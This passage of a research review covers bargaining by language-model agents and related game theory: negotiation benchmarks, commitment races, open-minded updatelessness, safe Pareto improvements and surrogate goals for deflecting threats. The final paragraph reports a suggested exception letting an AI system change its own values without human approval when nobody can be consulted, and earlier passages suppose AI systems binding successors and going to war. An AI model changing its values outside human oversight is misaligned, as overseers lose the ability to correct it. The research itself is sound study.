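In one exchange, the packages clashed. The buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the second reversed the increase that the first had asked for. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents can state a trade but can't coordinate trades over several turns. The agents may also never have generated the best packages, because the plan called for one concession and one demand at a time, and the most valuable deal might have required changing four or five terms together.

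### Choosing badly between two listed actions

Researchers can rule out a failure to generate an option by listing every option in the prompt. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using repeated games with two actions, A and B. The prompt also gave all the payoffs and the history of play. The opponent chose between A and B at random with fixed odds, which the model had to estimate from the history.

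Sobotka and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the opponent's odds from the model's internal activity just before it chooses. They then worked out which action would earn the most if that estimate were correct. With Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play closed 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of what remained.

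The models also did worse than they could have by acting on the estimates they gave when asked directly. This comparison doesn't rely on a probe, which might extract information that the model can't use. The study is therefore the clearest evidence in this area of agents that know an option and fail to use it. However, the prompt required a single letter with no explanation, so agents that can write out their reasoning first may do better.

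Sobotka and colleagues also tested how strongly these estimates influence the models' actions. When they altered the model's internal activity to represent a different opponent, its choices in these games moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the model's choices a lot but did not reliably improve its payoffs. The models tended to favour one of the two letters regardless of the payoffs, which explains part of their poor play.

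In four of five tests, the probe's estimates of hidden facts were more accurate than the models' stated answers. A model's written reasoning may therefore omit some of what the model has computed, and an option's absence from the text is weak evidence that the model never represented it.

### What a fixed menu changes

Free-text bargaining makes it hard to tell what the agents have agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao reread three such negotiations that their software had counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* by giving agents a menu of commands. An agent can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait, or quit. Prices are binding only in offers, not in messages.

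Five models negotiated the price of single items in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In two thirds of these, the buyer's highest acceptable price was above the seller's lowest, and the difference was the gain they could share. As sellers, OpenAI's o3 took 77% of this gain on average and closed 96% of the possible deals, while DeepSeek-V3 took 50% of the gain. o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, and the others at about twice theirs. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, took the smallest share of the gain (24%) and closed the smallest share of possible deals (86%). All the agents had the same commands and instructions, and every pair negotiated over the same items, so these differences come from how the models used the commands.

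In the remaining third, no price suited both sides, and at least one of them should have quit. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases. Its instructions included its price limit and "quit" was one of its listed actions, so it failed to use an option it knew about. Such errors were rare overall, at 2.3% or less for every model as a seller.

Bergemann and colleagues did not run a free-text version for comparison, so their study doesn't measure the menu's effect. A menu can also exclude good agreements. Only the price counted towards the score in this study, so neither side could gain from a package deal that traded, say, a lower price for later delivery.

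### Training agents to use their options

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, with the same commands. The models first imitated transcripts of negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. When the 8B model was the buyer against GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the gain from 22% to 41%, but reinforcement learning lowered it to 20%. As a seller, the 14B model closed 97% of possible deals before training. This fell to 49% after imitation and rose to 99% after reinforcement learning.

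After imitation had taught the models to hold out for better terms, reinforcement learning taught them to close the deal. The outcome-based part of the reward was zero for walking away or accepting a loss, and positive for any profitable deal. The training thus changed how readily the models turned down a deal, though that option had always been available to them.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning in a market where one seller faces three buyers. One buyer can pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%. The seller doesn't know which is which, and all three open with similar low bids. The seller can send seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer, so it has to decide how to divide them among the buyers.

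Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B and compared it with 12 untrained sellers on 128 products absent from its training data. In the table, the possible gain is the list price minus the seller's cost.

| Seller | Buyers contacted, out of 3 | Negotiations ending in a deal | Deals made with the highest-budget buyer | Share of possible gain per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 2.94 | 68.0% | 38.2% | 18.1% |
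| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 1.74 | 65.3% | 42.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 2.39 | 35.5% | 57.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 2.47 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 70.0% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.1 contacted almost every buyer, but it chose the best one only slightly more often than a random pick would (33%). It clearly had the option of selling to that buyer. Because the budgets were hidden, it may not have learned enough from its messages to know which buyer was best, which would mean it examined all the options but too superficially. It could equally have made poor use of what the buyers revealed.

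The trained seller contacted about as many buyers as before, so most of its improvement came from how it used its messages. In one test, the list price was $34.99 and the seller's cost was $18.75. The untrained model talked to one buyer and sold for $19.00. The trained model asked all three buyers for the full list price and watched who raised their bid. One buyer's bid rose from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

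This test used the same possible seller actions, buyer model, range of budgets and message limits as training. Liu and colleagues then changed several of these at once, with five buyers, nine messages, more varied budgets and no control over the opening bids. The trained seller still had the highest average reward, 0.540 compared with 0.400 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but its lead was smaller than in the earlier test, where the rewards were 0.580 and 0.123. The new buyers came from different stages of one model's training, so they were probably more familiar to the seller than another company's agents would be.

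In this second test, the buyer with the most money made the highest opening bid 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 without reasoning contacted only 1.11 of the five buyers on average, yet made 69% of its deals with the best one. An agent loses little by leaving options unexamined when an easily obtained signal identifies the right one.

Liu and colleagues penalised the seller for dealing below cost, while Bergemann and colleagues gave such deals the same outcome reward as walking away. This difference may be one reason reinforcement learning worked better in the multi-buyer market. The studies also differ in their models, opponents and number of buyers, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

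### People in the same bargaining game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave language-model agents the same starting positions. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and the other colours had a different private value for each player, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another.

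GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less than people. Both models date from 2024. A program written for this game did best. It estimated the other players' values and searched for the trade with the highest expected gain. In the simplest version of the game, it earned 74% of the theoretical maximum, although the other players often rejected its offers.

People tended to propose trades of similar numbers of chips. Like even splits, such offers can cause people to miss deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ann values red chips at 90 cents each, Bob values them at 60 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. Bob won't give ten red chips for ten green ones, because he would lose a dollar. But if Ann offers ten green chips for six red ones, she gains 40 cents and he gains $1.40. The record of trades doesn't show whether people failed to think of uneven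 offers or thought of them but considered them unfair.

The language models did the opposite, often offering more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other players usually accepted. Many of these offers lost the proposer money, which the model could have worked out from the values in its prompt. Qian and colleagues also tried a version that generated several candidate offers before choosing one, but it did not earn significantly more. This suggests that having too few candidates was not the main problem, unless the extra candidates all resembled the first.

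The chip game allowed only trades of one colour for another, so it did not test larger packages. People overlook such packages too. A 1996 study by Thompson and Hrebec, cited by Bergemann and colleagues, found that negotiators routinely miss trades across issues that would benefit both sides, even when they are trying to cooperate.

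## What happens when an agent commits itself before it knows all the options?

An agent can gain by binding itself before the others do, as a driver in Chicken can by visibly locking the steering wheel. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this advantage can start a race among agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to commitments others have already made, so each wants to commit first. Each would choose better if it spent longer learning about the situation and the other agents, but the race gives it a reason to commit sooner, when it has thought of fewer options.

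Early commitments can also clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each commit to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair split. Each treats the other's idea of a fair demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

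One reply is that a sensible agent would not reward whoever commits first. Suppose two agents have to divide $10. One thinks $5 each is fair, and the other demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. If the first agent accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the demand earns just under $5 on average, which is less than the fair split would give. Kokotajlo agrees that rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but is not confident that the first powerful AI systems will. This defence also requires an agent to judge what is fair, which is harder if the demand concerns something it has never considered.

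*Boomerang* proposes a protocol in which agents register their commitments with a shared mechanism and can withdraw them until a fixed deadline. Each agent sends its final decision in a form that nobody can read until the deadline, so it can't prove early that it will keep its commitment. An agent that discovers a better option before the deadline could therefore still withdraw. The protocol works only if agents cannot bind themselves in some other way, because an agent that could would keep the advantage of moving first.

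### Alice and the opponent she never imagined

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) asks what an agent should do if it becomes aware of something important after it has committed. The agent in its example, Alice, is "updateless", meaning she follows the plan that looked best at the start, even if she would choose differently after seeing what happens. She plays Chicken with the payoffs used earlier: 0 for daring while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other dares, and −10 each for a crash. Her opponent moves first but predicts her plan perfectly and chooses the best reply to it.

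Alice's two relevant plans are to always dare or to yield, which means swerving if the predictor dares and daring if it swerves. If the predictor foresees that she will yield, it dares and she gets −1. If it foresees that she will always dare, it swerves and she gets 0. An agent that reconsidered after each move would yield, because −1 is better than −10 once the predictor has dared. Being updateless therefore gets Alice 1 more than she would get by reconsidering.

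Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice plans. Let *p* be the probability that she is facing one.

| Alice's plan | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Yield if dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two plans are equally good when *p* is 1/10. Above that, Alice should yield.

If Alice has never conceived of a crazy predictor, she plans to dare and is sure that the predictor will swerve. If it dares instead, she sees something that her picture of the game ruled out. Macé and colleagues assume that she then becomes aware of crazy predictors, and they represent the change with the forests of game trees described earlier. She could continue in three ways:

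- A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery and dares.
- An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the start, had she been aware of them. She then follows the plan that would have been best with that probability, so she yields if *p* is above 1/10.
- An unexploitable open-minded Alice does the same, unless changing her plan would let an opponent exploit her. In that case she keeps the old plan, so here she dares.

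Open-mindedness differs from ordinary updating. An agent that updated on what it saw would yield regardless of *p*, because the predictor has already dared. An open-minded Alice who settles on *p* = 1/20 still dares, because always daring was worth −0.5 at the start and yielding was worth −1. She dares even though she will crash, since a normal predictor would have swerved and she is therefore facing a crazy one.

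### Exploiting an agent by making it aware

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. Suppose she would treat the two types as equally likely once she was aware of both, so *p* is 1/2. The predictor foresees that she will yield if it dares, because the dare will make her think of crazy predictors. So it dares and gets 0 instead of −1, while Alice gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent's best move can make the agent aware of something new, after which the plan the agent considers best earns less against that opponent than its old plan would have.

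A closed-minded Alice is safe from this, but she crashes into every crazy predictor. With *p* at 1/2, she averages −5, while an open-minded Alice averages −1. Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the open-minded plan, even though it is sometimes exploitable, because it is the best plan by Alice's own revised probabilities. She loses 1 to normal predictors but avoids losing 10 to crazy ones. They think the unexploitable version "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation".

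The argument depends on Alice choosing a sensible value for *p*, which the theory does not provide. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged after a discovery, but it does not fix the probability of the new one. Alice had only one type of predictor in mind before, so the rule does not help her. An opponent who can choose which possibility to bring to her attention would also benefit from picking one whose probability she will overestimate. If only 5% of predictors are crazy but she believes half are, she yields and gets −1, when always daring would have averaged −0.5.

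An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, the agent may fear adopting beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or others may respond better to a closed-minded agent. For instance, a closed-minded plan may be easier to predict and so deter opponents more effectively. An agent that becomes closed-minded for this last reason could end up back in a commitment race.

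### When the missing item is an action

Alice knew every action in the game but was unaware of a type of opponent. Macé, Clifton and Kollin do not work through a case where an agent is unaware of an action, but their definitions can be applied to one.

Suppose the drivers can also compromise by taking turns to go first, in which case each loses 0.3. Alice hasn't thought of this, but the predictor can make her aware of it by offering it. If she is certain that the predictor is normal, being open-minded does her no harm. She sees that if she plans to refuse the offer and dare, the predictor will swerve, so she still dares and gets 0. More generally, an open-minded agent that is correctly certain of its opponent's type can't end up worse off by discovering a new action it can take, because it can still follow its old plan and switches only if a new one earns more.

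Exploitation becomes possible again if some opponents are stubborn, meaning that they offer to take turns and dare if Alice refuses. If she meets one with probability *q*, refusing is worth −10*q* to her and accepting is worth −0.3, so she should accept if *q* is above 3%. Normal predictors then have a reason to make the offer too, because they lose 0.3 by taking turns and 1 by swerving. Alice loses 0.3 to them, compared with 1 in the original example. A compromise with a smaller loss therefore reduces the damage from exploitation, and it is worth accepting even when few opponents would insist on it.

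If taking turns earned each driver 1, an open-minded Alice would accept and both would gain. A closed-minded Alice would refuse, leaving herself with 0 and the predictor with −1. So an agent that commits without knowing about a compromise can leave both sides worse off, even if it never crashes.

Closed-mindedness can also be hard to define. A plan to "always dare" was made without offers in mind, so it may not specify how to answer one. Macé and colleagues mention a related problem, in which the agent learns that an action in its plan is impossible. They suggest that the agent could then become open-minded or follow the closest plan it can still carry out.

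### Agreements that are safe whatever the players would have done

Two players can sometimes avoid the worst results of a conflict without agreeing who should win it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that does this no matter how the players would have played the original game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which one player has an extra action, "concede". Here Ann chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and Ann's payoff comes first:

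| | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Ann swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Bob would never concede, because swerving always gives him more. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6.

The players could simply toss a coin to decide who dares and who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if each expects to win the original game and get 5, neither will accept the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have them play a "token game". Ann and Bob each choose a token labelled "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement determines what they then do in the real game and what they pay each other. The agreement gives these payoffs:

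| | Bob's token: dare | Bob's token: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's token: dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Ann's token: swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The agreement produces these payoffs as follows:

- If Ann's token is "dare" and Bob's is "swerve", Bob concedes and Ann pays him 3 of her 8.
- If the tokens are the other way round, Bob concedes and Ann pays him 5.
- If both tokens are "swerve", Bob concedes and Ann pays him 4.
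- If both tokens are "dare", a random draw makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, which averages −2 each.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the other player dares less than one sixth of the time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players would choose their tokens just as they would have chosen their moves. Whatever they choose, nobody does worse than in the original game. The player who would have won still gets 5, the one who would have swerved alone gets 3 instead of 1, and after a clash each player gets −2 instead of −9.

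Without "concede", no agreement with payments can do this. Three of the four remaining outcomes reach the highest possible total, 6, so in those outcomes one player's payoff can rise only if the other's falls. The payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 must therefore stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so the −9 for a crash must stay too.

This suggests that pruning can do harm that ordinary play would not reveal. A program that deletes "concede" loses nothing when it plays Chicken, because Bob should never choose that action alone. But if both players have deleted it, they can't write the agreement that depends on it, so they can't get the improved payoffs. This conclusion is an inference from the example. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players know the full game, and they do not study unaware players.

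If only one player still knows about "concede", that player has little reason to hide it, because mentioning it makes the agreement possible and doesn't change how either player should play the original game.

Some safe Pareto improvements don't need an unused action. If "concede" did not exist and Ann got 6 instead of 5 for daring while Bob swerves, an agreement with payments could still raise Ann's other payoffs without lowering Bob's. If the winner gets 5 whoever it is, the players could sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose the token "dare". Whichever tokens they choose, they would play an outcome worth 6 in total and use payments to give each player the original payoff for those tokens. If both tokens are "dare", those payoffs add up to −18, which leaves 24 for the buyer. If each player chooses "dare" one sixth of the time, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or about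 0.67, and the players can split whatever the buyer pays for it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments offered a safe Pareto improvement in 46% of them, compared with 9% for token games without payments. But in 33% of all the games, only one player could gain. The other would lose nothing by agreeing, but would have no reason to agree.

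### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which suggests that an agent adopt a "meaningless" extra goal as a target for threats.

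Suppose a rival tells a firm's AI agent that it will spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless the firm leaves a market. The firm could make its agent care just as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 of the rival's own money. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the firm is unharmed. This new option helps the firm only if the rival knows about it and believes that the agent will respond as promised.

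Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to such substitute threats as they would to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each came with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

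- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step was a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

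Separate conversations matter because a model might be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the three-step procedure, the responding model receives only an ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. Their main measure was the squared difference between how often the model gave in to the money-burning threat under each method and how often it originally gave in to the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original behaviour, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models they compared.

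A surrogate goal should not affect what an agent does when nobody is making threats. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
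| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects overall. Like fine-tuning, it had little or no effect on general ability tests. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their results support the three-step procedure.

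The models are old by late-2026 standards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and also used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, among other models. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The instructions also partly shaped the default behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers wrote a detailed prompt to correct both problems before testing any surrogate goals.

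The agents also had only two options, to give in or not. A real firm might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The threats came from fixed texts, so the experiment could not show whether a rival would learn of the surrogate goal, trust it and switch to the harmless threat.

### Objections and replies

*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that a surrogate goal weakens its owner's bargaining position if the surrogate threat is more attractive to carry out than the original. This could happen if the firm's agent cared as much about the rival burning $50 as about $100 of advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues made the two threats cost the same, but then the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly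 cheaper, though this leaves the owner a little worse off. Getting this balance right requires knowing how attractive each threat is, and Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most settings at least one side does not know this exactly.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage agents to demand more. This should not happen in the token game, because the payoffs from swerving and crashing improve together, leaving the incentive to dare unchanged. The problem is more serious for surrogate goals. The firm loses nothing when a rival burns money, so it would like its agent to resist more often, and a rival that expects this has no reason to use the harmless threat.

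One reply is to let others verify that an agent's demands have not changed, but it is unclear what those demands should be compared with. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side joins the agreement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. The agent does not punish the other side for joining, but it has become more aggressive because it expected an agreement. Researchers disagree about whether the comparison with the 50% demand matters.

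Players may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt. In Chicken with "concede", one safe agreement adds 2 to all of Ann's payoffs and leaves Bob's unchanged, and another does the reverse. If Ann commits to accepting only the first and Bob only the second, they are in a commitment race again. They would then play the original game and lose the improvement, but be no worse off than before.

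The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that in 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would each choose the same safe Pareto improvement. In one such scheme, agents keep their original demands but each proposes a less destructive fallback, which they use if they clash and their proposals match. The results assume that the agents commit independently, can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect those who reject the scheme to punish those who use it. The proposals can match only if both sides have thought of the same fallback.

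Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, that a safe Pareto improvement is better than certain default strategies but not necessarily every alternative. Ann might prefer the token game to ordinary Chicken and still do better with some other commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees the work of DiGiovanni and colleagues as one way to answer this objection, because it aims for agreements that improve on any strategies the agents might start with.

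Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands also cares about the substitute threats. An earlier commitment can rule them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who, without having thought about surrogate goals, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted, but only developers who know about surrogate goals would think to include it.
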